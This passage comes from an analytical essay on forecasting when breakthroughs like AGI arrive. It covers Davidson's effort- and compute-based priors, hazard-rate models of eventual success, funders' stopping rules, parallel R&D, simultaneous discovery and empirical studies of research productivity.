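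Davidson also tried counting each researcher-year as a trial. When research is growing exponentially, this puts most of the probability in a fairly narrow range of dates. It also means that after a thousand years of growing effort and failure, a forecaster would be as confident as ever of success in the next year. He rejected the approach for both reasons.

He set the chance for each 1% step so that an ordinary research field would get the same forecast as in his calendar-year version. For an ordinary field's growth rate he used 4.3% a year, the average rise in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research contained about 2.5 times as many 1% steps as a year in an ordinary field.

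One can reproduce his result with the calendar-year formula. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 failures, and the 16 years up to 2036 bring 40 more tries. With a first-year chance of 1/300,

chance of AGI by 2036 = 40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

The faster growth multiplies the number of tries by 2.5 but only doubles the chance, because it also adds to the past failures. Davidson's other sources estimate that AI research grows by 3% to 21% a year, which would give forecasts from 3% to 11%. If ordinary fields grow at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, AI's growth looks less exceptional and the forecast drops to 5%.

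He estimates that the first doubling of AI researcher-years had about a 6% chance of producing AGI, which, given the failures up to 2020, implies a chance of less than 4% for the next doubling. With α = 0.3, the chance for the next doubling would be 19%, and the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 would be 39% with the same 11% growth. The forecast therefore depends on the starting estimate just as much when it counts effort instead of years.

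Davidson also considered an example in which the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stays constant. The probability that AGI has still not arrived is 67% when growth stops and 51% after 10,000 years of research. If the model counted each calendar year as a trial, instead of measuring trials by research effort, the probability after 10,000 years would be 3%. Probably nobody believes either 10,000-year figure, but the comparison shows how strongly the model depends on growth in research.

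### Davidson's count of computing

His other version defines a try as a 1% increase in the computing used in the largest AI training run to date. That amount had grown much faster than the number of researchers. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of about a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, used roughly $4.6 million worth of computing. For the most expensive training run by 2036, he considered a cautious figure of $100 million and an aggressive one of $100 billion.

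He then had to convert growth in computing into an equivalent growth in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI researcher-years had roughly doubled in a period of that length, so he treated five doublings of computing as equivalent to one doubling of research. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with cautious spending and about 12% with aggressive spending.

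His central figure for computing was higher, at 15%, because he averaged this method with three others that drew on biology. One of them, a log-uniform forecast, assumes that AGI needs at least as much computing as a human brain does in two weeks, and probably no more than the nervous systems of all animals did over evolution. These two amounts are twenty factors of ten apart. He reserved 20% for the possibility that AGI needs even more than evolution used, which left 4% for each factor of ten. By 2020 the largest training run had already passed the first 2.7 factors of ten, so 89% of the probability remained. Cautious spending would cover another 3.3 by 2036, and 3.3 × 4% / 89% is 15%. Aggressive spending would cover 6.3, which gives 28%.

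This method gives a high figure partly because it leaves out the decades when computers were far too weak. Starting the count in 1956 means counting all the growth in computing since then as failed attempts. Davidson gave the later start half the weight, and conceded that all the estimates based on computing were speculative.

All these results date from 2021, and company spending since then changes both the number of failures so far and the number of tries still to come. If growth has stayed at 11%, the researcher-year version has about 174 failures by the end of 2026 and 25 more tries in the ten years to 2036, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 25/498, or 5%.

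### Minimum costs and slow routes

The doubling rule fails when people know something about the size of the job. At the start of 2020 nobody had spent anything on a COVID-19 vaccine, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have added almost nothing to the chance of protecting the world, because making and delivering billions of doses costs far more than that.

Suppose a project needs 1,000 units of predictable work, as in Cotton-Barratt's example, plus a discovery that could take anything from 1 to 10,000 units, with every factor of ten equally likely. The chance of finishing with a total of 1,000 units or less is zero, but with 1,100 units it is 50%. Applying the doubling rule to the total would greatly overestimate the chance of finishing below 1,000 units and greatly underestimate it just above that.

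A slow method that is certain to work has the opposite effect. Suppose a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere from 100 units to 10 million, but a routine search is sure to finish at 100,000. After 50,000 units without success, the log-uniform formula gives a 13% chance of success by 100,000, although success by then is certain. The routine search will probably be what solves the problem, since a shortcut has only about a 13% chance of turning up first.

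### When success tomorrow is implausible

Both versions of the model always leave some chance that the next unit of effort will succeed, which is often unrealistic. As Cotton-Barratt admits, we know that spending another $100 on fusion today will not produce a working power station tonight.

Fallenstein and Mennen avoided the problem by forecasting when researchers would have a clear idea of how much progress AGI still needed, rather than when AGI would arrive. *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, compares this to predicting when an aeroplane will start to taxi to the runway, which it has to do before it can take off. Researchers could get that clear idea suddenly even if AGI itself could not arrive suddenly. But the forecast leaves out the time from then until AGI arrives.

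Davidson's remedy of counting ruled-out years as failures works here too. In the example with effort growing by 25% a year, ruling out success in the first two years lowers the ten-year chance from 49% to 41%. If spending is frozen, the chance falls from 28% to 20%, a proportionally larger drop, because success was most likely in the early years.

People shouldn't use the model when they can measure how much of the job is done. The number of transistors on a chip, Davidson's example, rose so steadily for decades that extending the trend was a much better way to predict when it would pass a given level. Progress towards a missing idea is rarely so easy to measure.

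The case for preparing early still holds after these corrections. According to MIRI, a Pareto distribution gives more reason to plan for the short term than a less lopsided distribution with the same median. Under Lindy's law, for example, a problem that has gone unsolved for 60 years has a 50% chance of being solved within the next 60 years and a 25% chance of being solved within the next 20. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would put the chance of a solution within 20 years at about 2%.

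### Searches that beat logarithmic returns

Logarithmic returns come from not knowing how hard a problem is, so they don't apply to some searches where the difficulty is known. If a chemist is sure that exactly one of a million compounds will work, each test adds the same one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

The returns can also depend on how much ideas vary in quality. Suppose researchers generate many proposals and keep the best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 proposals will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. These returns are slightly worse than logarithmic, since each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before. But if a few proposals are enormously better than the rest, each tenfold increase could triple the quality of the best one.

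Searching through many proposals helps only if someone can recognise the outstanding one. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check a finished proof with little computation, which makes very large searches worthwhile. A drug or a reactor design needs expensive trials, so generating more candidates soon stops helping.

Planning several steps ahead is harder to speed up. With ten options at each step, a million evaluations are enough to look six steps ahead. Someone with good enough judgement to discard all but three options at each step can look about twelve steps ahead with the same number of evaluations, but each further step still triples the number needed. Better judgement therefore adds more steps for each doubling of effort, but the number of steps still grows only logarithmically with effort.

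### Which effort counts

A single total also omits how researchers divided their effort among approaches. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a researcher who cannot tell whether an attempt failed because the approach was wrong or because the problem is hard. The best strategy in the model is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. Suppose each approach independently has a 20% chance of being sound. If 100,000 researcher-years on one approach end in failure, that may be only weak evidence that the problem is hard. If the same effort fails across twenty approaches, the evidence is much stronger, because there is only about a 1% chance that all twenty were unsound.

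The total also treats a thousand people working for one year as equal to a hundred working for ten. Davidson acknowledges that his preferred count leaves out the benefit of spreading research over time, which lets people learn from earlier results. This omission makes a sudden rush of spending look more useful than it is. He also points out that none of his versions count rapid growth in a field as evidence of progress, although money and researchers tend to follow success. Their forecasts are therefore too low for a field that is growing because its methods work.

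Forecasters who count research effort also have to decide whose work to include, a choice they avoid by counting calendar years. Suppose a field has used 100,000 researcher-years and is about to use another 100,000. With α = 0.3, the chance of success is 19%. But if neighbouring fields have already put 900,000 researcher-years into the same missing idea under other names, the new work adds only a tenth to the total, and the chance is 3%. For AI, a forecaster could count only the people trying to build AGI, or everyone who has worked on statistics, computer science and the study of the brain.

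## When sustained funding makes eventual success likely

A funder may care less about when a breakthrough will arrive than about whether continued funding will eventually produce it. Supporters of long searches often argue that it will, though they admit that nobody can name the missing idea or its date. They reason that the goal breaks no known law of nature, many able people want to reach it, and each year those people try new approaches with better instruments and more background knowledge. Most attempts will fail, but only one has to succeed. They conclude that if the search continues long enough, the probability of success should be close to the probability that the goal is possible.

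A formula shows what this argument assumes. Let s be the solvability of the problem, the probability that the goal can be reached at all by the kind of research that people are funding. Let Λ be the cumulative hazard of the whole search if the goal is reachable. Then

chance of success = s × (1 − e^(−Λ)).

With s = 0.8, the chance is 51% when Λ is 1 and 76% when Λ is 3. If Λ keeps growing, the chance approaches 80% but never exceeds it. The argument therefore holds only if s is high and Λ doesn't level off.

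Whether a problem can be solved depends on the method as well as the goal. Physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from other elements by nuclear reactions, so the alchemists' goal was possible. But the alchemists were heating and mixing chemicals, which can't turn one element into another, so a thousand more years of funding for that work would not have helped.

*A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2017) describes a search as a series of random draws from a set of M things. If all are equally likely to turn up and none are known at the start, the expected share found after T draws is 1 − (1 − 1/M)^T. For a set of 1,000, that is 63% after 1,000 draws and 95% after 3,000. Supporters of long searches expect this pattern, but it applies only to things in the set, so a chemist who tests every compound in a library still won't find a drug that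 the library doesn't contain.

### How fast the hazard rate can fall

The hazard rate can keep falling forever without ruining the argument, provided that it falls slowly enough. Suppose that a search is ten years old and has a hazard rate of 3% a year if the goal is reachable. If the rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the age of the search, it will be 1.5% after 20 years and 0.3% after 100. If it falls in proportion to 1/t², it will be 0.75% after 20 years and 0.03% after 100. Adding up the rates from year 10 onwards gives

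Λ = 0.3 × ln(t/10) for a rate falling as 1/t,

Λ = 3 × (1/10 − 1/t) for a rate falling as 1/t².

The first expression grows without limit, though very slowly. The second never reaches 0.3, so the chance of success stays below 26% even if the search continues forever.

| Age of the search | Chance of success by then, constant 3% | Rate falling as 1/t | Rate falling as 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 26% | 19% | 14% |
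| 50 years | 70% | 38% | 21% |
| 100 years | 93% | 50% | 24% |
| 1,000 years | over 99% | 75% | 26% |
| 10,000 years | over 99% | 87% | 26% |

Under flat spending, the Pareto model gives a rate of success that falls as 1/t, which makes eventual success certain. But success may take a very long time, because the chance of failure halves only each time the search becomes ten times as old. Few institutions have lasted a thousand years, so funding may end before the search succeeds.

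A rate could fall as fast as 1/t² if researchers were running out of approaches, or if funders kept cutting the budget. This would be hard to notice early on. By year 20, the chances of success under the two falling rates are similar, at 19% and 14%, so failure up to that point would be almost no evidence of which rate applies.

### What failure teaches

A long run of failure also lowers the estimate of s, as in the earlier example of a goal that might be impossible. If s starts at 0.8 and the hazard rate for a reachable goal is a constant 3% a year, then over 50 years Λ is 1.5 and the chance of success is 0.8 × (1 − 0.22), or 62%.

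If the 50 years pass without success, either the goal is unreachable (20% at the start) or the researchers were unlucky with a reachable one (0.8 × 0.22, or 18%). The probability that the goal is reachable therefore falls to 18/(18 + 20), or 47%, and the chance of success in the next 50 years is 0.47 × 0.78, or 37%.

| Years of failure so far | Probability that the goal is reachable | Chance of success in the next 50 years |
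|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 62% |
| 50 | 47% | 37% |
| 100 | 17% | 13% |
| 150 | 4% | 3% |

These figures are consistent with the original forecast, which allowed for a long period of failure. But someone who takes over the funding after 50 years without success and still puts the chance of eventual success at 80% is ignoring the evidence from those years.

The calculation changes if the hazard rate is uncertain too. Suppose that a reachable goal is equally likely to have a rate of 3% or 0.3%. After 50 years of failure, the probability that the goal is reachable is still 68%, because a low rate would explain the failure. But the chance of success in the next 50 years is only 19%. This forecaster is more confident than the first that the goal is reachable, but thinks success within 50 years is only half as likely. A funder therefore needs to know the probability of success within the period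 that matters to them, as well as the probability that the goal is reachable.

### When a funder should stop

Economists have worked out how long it makes sense to continue under these conditions. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), Keller, Rady and Cripps study a choice between a safe project with a known payoff and a risky one that pays out at random times if it is good and never if it is bad. One of their examples is a group of health authorities choosing between an established drug and a new one that may be much better or almost useless.

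While nothing happens, the odds that the risky project is good shrink steadily. With a hazard rate of 3%, odds that begin at 4 to 1 fall by about 3% a year. The first success proves that the project is good. Because of this possible news, it is worth continuing for a while even after the safe project has the better expected payoff. But there is a limit. A single funder should stop when the probability that the project is good falls to

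r / (r + (r + λ)(G − 1)),

where λ is the hazard rate of a good project, r is the rate at which the funder discounts future payoffs, and G is how many times as much a good risky project pays as the safe one.

Suppose that λ and r are both 3%, G is 2, and the project initially has an 80% chance of being good. The funder should stop when that probability falls to one-third, whereas someone who ignored the value of learning would stop at one-half. It takes 69 years for the odds to fall from 4:1 to 1:2. A good project has a one-in-eight chance of producing nothing in that time and being abandoned. The overall chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 7/8, or 70% instead of 80%, even though the funder has made no mistake.

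Having more funders helps only if they cooperate. Under the same assumptions, four funders acting together would continue until the probability fell to one-sixth, and would abandon only one good project in 20. But funders who can see each other's results have a reason to let the others pay. Keller and colleagues show that when all four follow the same strategy and each acts in its own interest, they stop at one-third, as a single funder would, and together pay for no more research than that funder would alone. If they take turns in ever smaller steps, they can do almost the right amount of research, but too slowly.

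This result depends on funders seeing everything the others do. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) reviews models that relax this assumption, and in some of them funders support the right amount of research or even too much.

The safe and risky projects in these models are fixed, but real researchers can also think of new approaches. In Wu's model of problem-solving, this can make it worth persisting indefinitely. If a researcher works on the same few approaches for long enough without success, the most likely explanation is that all of them were flawed. But the researcher learns nothing about how hard the problem is from failing with a flawed approach. Their estimate of the difficulty therefore gradually returns to its starting value, and a new approach becomes worth trying again.

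This holds only if a "hard" problem is slow to solve rather than impossible. If it might be impossible, the researcher should stop looking for new approaches after trying a certain number. The choice between persisting and giving up therefore depends largely on what the pessimists think is wrong, so funders should ask them.

### Parallel approaches

In Wu's model, the chance of success with a fixed set of approaches can't exceed the chance that at least one of them is sound, however long researchers work on them. To keep Λ growing, researchers have to add approaches.

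Ten independent approaches with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). But if all ten succeed or fail together because they depend on the same assumption, the chance is still 10%. Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose the shared assumption has a 50% chance of being true and, if it is, each approach has an independent 20% chance of success. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 45%. Adding more approaches that depend on the same assumption cannot raise that chance above 50%.

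The American atomic bomb project is probably the most famous example of parallel research. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recounts that officials at first supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb. In May 1942, each was expected to cost about $100 million. Their rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. Two other methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

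The five methods gave good protection against engineering problems, because a centrifuge failure was only weak evidence that diffusion would fail too. But all five relied on the same underlying physics, and would have been useless if an explosive chain reaction had been impossible. To judge how diversified a portfolio is, it is therefore more useful to ask which single error would make every project fail than to count the projects.

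In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson recommended such duplication to the US Air Force for large technical advances, when nobody knows which design is best and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. In 1961 he published an example in which each prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The prototype has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months.

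| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because two are more likely to reveal a good design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best. The last row comes from Scherer, who objected that Nelson had ignored the option of building a second prototype only if the first turned out badly. That option is cheaper than building two at once, but slower.

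Every strategy in this example ends with a working aircraft, so parallel work saves only time. Likewise, researchers who try the ten approaches above one after another have the same 65% chance of success as those who try them all at once, as long as they get to the tenth. Working in sequence also lets researchers apply what they learn from each attempt to the next, but working in parallel is safer if the money might run out.

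Scherer also calculated how to combine the two strategies. In his example, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the aim is a 95% chance of at least one success. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period and increases the number to 17 in the sixth, for a total of 60. The calculation assumes that the projects' outcomes are independent.

### Simultaneous discovery

If a search depends on one brilliant person having one particular thought, the hazard rate could be tiny. There is some reassurance in how often several people have made the same discovery independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?"

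The sociologist Robert Merton went further with his 1961 hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. One piece of evidence was that Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. Merton still thought geniuses were important. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) suggests that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

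One explanation, from the 1987 article *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, is that researchers share a public list of problems and know many of the same ways to attack them. If a problem is widely known, the ideas needed to solve it probably are too.

Simultaneous discoveries are much less common than the famous examples suggest. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count ordinary discoveries as well as famous ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, this implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists record their protein structures in a database before publication, and in 2.9% of cases more than one team had been working on the same protein. Only about 0.02%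 of US patents had a rival claim to the same invention.

Clancy uses these figures to estimate that, if their discoverers had dropped the idea, most individual papers would not have been replaced by somebody else's within 20 years. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 54% to 67%. If the 2% to 3% applies to a two-year project instead, that chance rises to between 74% and 82%.

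But the odds are much better for ideas that people can see will be important. The most popular group of related proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance of a second discovery is 10%, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 12%. This supports the argument for sustained funding where many researchers are pursuing an agreed goal.

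But the missing idea may be harder to recognise than the goal. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Thousands of researchers can work on a famous problem without reading any work from the small field that contains the idea they need.

Periods when scientists could not communicate are a partial test. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics grew less alike each year. The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. In 1990 Persi Diaconis of Harvard said that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to solve it. He then got help from a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. American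 mathematics was large and well funded but had not reproduced that work.

The type of discovery may also matter. Clancy has suggested elsewhere that many paths probably lead to the universal regularities of nature, which would make them safer bets than a particular invention. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* argues that even an expected discovery depends on chance and on what particular scientists know.

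### Why lists of multiple discoveries mislead

A list of multiple discoveries can't include the ones that several people could have made but nobody did, so it can't show how often scientists miss such discoveries.

Statistical models give a rough idea of what a record of multiple discoveries leaves out. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, 184 apples have two hands on them and 61 have three. These numbers follow the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent, unlikely events happen. They are close to Merton's record, in which 179 discoveries had two discoverers and 51 had three. But in the same model, 368 apples have only one hand on them and 368 have none.

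The proportion of untouched apples is e^(−Λ), as in the formula for eventual success, with Λ equal to 1. This is about 37%, so the historical record is compatible with scientists having missed more than a third of the discoveries within reach. If they keep searching at the same rate, the share still missed falls to 14% after a second round and 5% after a third. Sustained funding would pay for those rounds.

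The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton also fitted Poisson models to lists of multiple discoveries. In *Creativity in Science* (2004), he treats chance as the primary cause of discovery, with logic, genius and the spirit of the age raising or limiting the odds. The fit is only weak evidence for this view, because the lists omit potential discoveries that nobody made and nearly all those made only once, which together make up most of the distribution. Scientists also usually stop pursuing a discovery once they hear that a colleague has made it.

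Some entries may not be independent discoveries either. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports an automated search of physics papers that found 18,417 possible simultaneous discoveries. The researchers checked 80 highly cited ones by hand and confirmed 64, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread their findings over several papers, so only 34 of the 80 were independent discoveries.

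Even discoverers who have never heard of each other usually share an education. *Measure for Measure* stresses that researchers who work independently of each other can still depend on the current knowledge in their field. Two people who find the same result may only have taken the same obvious next step. This doesn't matter when asking whether a field would have survived the loss of one scientist, but it matters a great deal when a missing idea conflicts with what everyone learned as a student, because the whole field can then fail to find it, like the ten projects with one shared flaw.

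Merton himself warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified very well. He wrote that we know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. If it took fifty competent people to produce two successes, a funder who supports only one of those people can't count on a success.

When others would have made the discovery anyway, funding mainly brings it forward. Getting a vaccine sooner is worth a lot, but a high chance of eventual success doesn't by itself justify a particular grant. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* adds that the less sure we are how hard a problem is, the less likely our own contribution is to make the difference. If we know that a problem needs exactly 100 units of effort and others will supply 95, another 10 will solve it. If it could need anything from 10 to 1,000, with each factor of ten equally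 likely, raising the total from 95 to 105 adds only about two percentage points to the chance of success.

### Whether the funding lasts

People who call a discovery inevitable usually assume that somebody will keep funding the search. The philosopher Kidd (2015) gives a definition under which a correct result is inevitable if any other "properly-resourced" and rigorous investigation of the same subject would have contained or implied it. This is reasonable as philosophy, but it assumes adequate funding, and a forecaster has to estimate how likely that funding is.

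The simplest way is to give cancellation a hazard rate of its own. If a search has a constant chance c of losing its funding each year, and a reachable goal has a hazard rate of λ, success comes before cancellation with probability λ/(λ + c). The formula for eventual success becomes

chance of success = s × λ / (λ + c).

With s = 0.8 and λ = 3%, a search that funders never cancel has an 80% chance of eventually succeeding. A cancellation rate of 1% a year lowers this to 60%, and a rate of 5% lowers it to 30%. In a long search, how long funders persist can matter more than how likely the problem is to be solvable.

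Gradual cuts have a similar effect. If a budget shrinks by 5% every year, total future spending equals only 20 years of spending at the present level. If the hazard rate shrinks in proportion to the budget, Λ never exceeds 0.6 and the chance of success never exceeds about 45%, even if the programme never closes.

Cancellation also depends on whether funders see progress, and AI research is one of the fields that have lost support after disappointing them. But in Cotton-Barratt's all-or-nothing model of breakthroughs, the year before success looks just like the first year. A funder who insists on results within ten years will close a search that hasn't succeeded by then, whether or not the goal is reachable. In the example with s = 0.8 and λ = 3%, this rule reduces the chance of success from 80% to 21%.

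Attempts to save money can do similar damage. Merton criticised the funding agencies of his day for trying to eliminate "wasteful duplication". He agreed that duplication is wasteful for routine problems that any competent scientist will solve. But he argued that awarding only one grant per basic problem could reduce the chance of solving it.

The terms of funding also affect which approaches researchers try. In a second part of his model, Wu considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur a share of the value of success. The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of thinking up new approaches but receives only part of the reward, and so tries too few of them and spends too long on each. As failures accumulate, both become more pessimistic, and the investor may have to offer a larger share to keep the search broad. In some cases, the investor does best by tolerating or even rewarding early failure.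 Few funders work this way, and researchers who need a grant renewed every few years have good reason to choose projects that reliably produce something to report.

A funder can reduce these problems by deciding at the start how many years of failure to accept. In the example with one safe and one risky project, the right limit was 69 years, longer than almost any scientist's career.

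## What extra research spending has produced

Economists have measured the returns to research for decades, but mostly in incremental output, such as patents, papers and improvements on established measures. Few studies try to count breakthroughs, and those that do rely on indirect signs, such as how later papers cite earlier ones.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), compares research effort with progress in several industries. They define research productivity as yearly percentage growth divided by the effective number of researchers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold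 since the 1930s while the growth it produces has fallen by almost half, so research productivity is down by a factor of 41.

Of their measures, the number of new drugs comes closest to a count of discoveries. Between 1970 and the mid-2010s, research effort rose ninefold and the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell to about a fifth. Nine times the effort therefore produced fewer than twice as many new drugs a year, and many of those were variations on existing ones.

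The equation behind these results is the one from Charles Jones, a co-author of the study, that Davidson used to count AI research:

progress per year = δ × L × A^φ.

Dividing both sides by A, the level of technology, gives the growth rate, δ × L / A^(1 − φ), where L is the number of researchers. If φ is exactly 1, A drops out, and a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever. If φ is below 1, every advance makes the next 1% improvement harder to achieve, so the number of researchers must keep rising to sustain steady growth.

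Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that φ is about 0.8 for computer chips. Each doubling of A then multiplies the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Over the 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers needed grows by a factor of 18. For the whole economy, φ is about −2.1, so each doubling of A multiplies the number needed by 2^3.1, or almost nine.

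If φ is below 1, a bigger budget raises growth most at the start. The growth rate in any year is proportional to that year's research divided by all the research done so far. Suppose a field has done the equivalent of 25 years of research at its present budget, and funders permanently double that budget. Growth is at first twice what it would have been without the increase. It is a third higher after 25 years and 11% higher after 100, although the level of technology stays permanently higher than it would have been.

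A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for saying that ideas are "harder" to find. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling that meant adding 2,300. A doubling today adds billions. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieves far more now than in 1971.

Neither benchmark measures breakthroughs. A company that kept up with Moore's law by inventing a new kind of transistor counts the same in these data as one that only shrank the old kind. The study is good evidence that keeping up an established trend takes more and more work, but weaker evidence about how often people have new ideas.

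### Large asteroids first

Researchers can measure difficulty more directly in a few fields. In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2011) studied asteroids, mammals and chemical elements. He assumed that large asteroids and large mammals are easier to find than small ones, and that heavy elements are harder to find because they are rare and unstable.

| Discovery | Measure of ease | Fall per year | Time to halve | Share of variation the curve explains |
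|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, 1802–2008 | Average diameter | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammals, 1760–2003 | Average weight | 2.6% | 27 years | 31% |
| Elements, 1669–2006 | Inverse of atomic weight | 0.7% | 93 years | 35% |

Yet biologists kept describing about 250 new mammals a decade, and chemists and physicists kept finding about four elements a decade. Arbesman models the number of discoveries as scientific output multiplied by ease of discovery, so if ease falls by 2.5% a year, a field has to increase its output by about 2.5% a year to keep making discoveries at the same rate.

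He acknowledges that the trend for mammals may partly reflect how small most mammals are. Each new asteroid is also one more item of a known kind. The breakthroughs in these fields were the methods of finding things, which could quickly make discovery much easier. In 1807 and 1808, for example, Humphry Davy used electrolysis, then a new technique, to isolate six metals that nobody had managed to extract before. A smooth curve fitted over three centuries averages out such jumps.

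### Grants on either side of a cutoff

Comparisons over time don't show what the money caused, because funders favour fields that already look promising. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research.

The NIH has 27 institutes, most of them devoted to a disease or a part of the body. About 180 committees, each expert in one scientific topic, score the applications. Each institute must then fund its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so it is largely luck if a research area gets more of them funded.

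Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on each side of the cutoff and expected half of each area's applications in this window to win. If an area had six and five won, it received a windfall of two grants. They calculated these windfalls for about 14,000 combinations of disease, scientific topic and year, then counted later patents by private companies. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. This figure is net of any patents lost because public money displaced private research. Half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for.

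The windfalls look random. Within the window, a better rank didn't predict more papers or patents, and an area's windfall in one year didn't predict its funding in the next.

The study also used ordinary regressions with detailed controls, which gave similar results. In these, 1% more funding went with about 0.78% more patents, so twice the money went with about 1.7 times as many patents. This is compatible with the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. The equation implies that, at a given level of technology, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, which is not far from 1.7 times. Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas at the same state of knowledge, while Bloom's group followed industries over decades in which the easier advances were used up.

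About 43% of NIH grants had some link to a patent, but a patent usually protects something incremental. Important results were much rarer. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5% of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug. At an average of $1.6 million per grant, the NIH spent at least $32 million for each grant that led to such a citation.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Azoulay, two of his co-authors and Matt Clancy traced the same links backwards, from drugs to grants. They identified grants that the NIH would probably not have made if its budget had been 40% smaller. More than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had patents citing research from at least one of those grants. Tracing backwards gives a different impression because most drugs draw on many grants, even though most grants contribute to no drug. Nobody could have picked out the useful grants beforehand.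 A citation doesn't prove, however, that the drug would not exist without the grant.

### When a field gets crowded

More funding usually means more papers, and Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that too many papers can hold new ideas back. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge each paper by how it relates to famous work they already know, which puts ideas that don't fit at a disadvantage. New ideas also compete with each other for attention. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. If the grains fall one at a time, they can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides interfere with each other and none gets far.

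"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a subject publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74, so the same papers stay at the top. New papers seldom reach the top in large fields, and those that do get there almost at once instead of slowly gaining readers.

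Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it was based on, which suggests that it replaced that work. They report the share of each field's papers that rank in the top 5% on this measure, and multiplying by the size of the field gives the number:

| Papers published in the field each year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
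|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Chu and Evans stress that the share of papers that are highly disruptive falls steeply as a field grows. The number of such papers still rises, though, and the chance of a breakthrough in a given period depends on that number. The first tenfold increase in a field's papers multiplies the number of highly disruptive ones by about four, and the second by only 1.7. That is about 50% more for each doubling of a small field and 17% more for each doubling of a large one.

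Chu and Evans compared fields and years rather than running an experiment, and they say they can't rule out other causes. The most obvious is that fields settle down as they age, but field size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time. Veteran researchers also cite the famous papers more when their field is larger, so the pattern isn't just a difference between generations.

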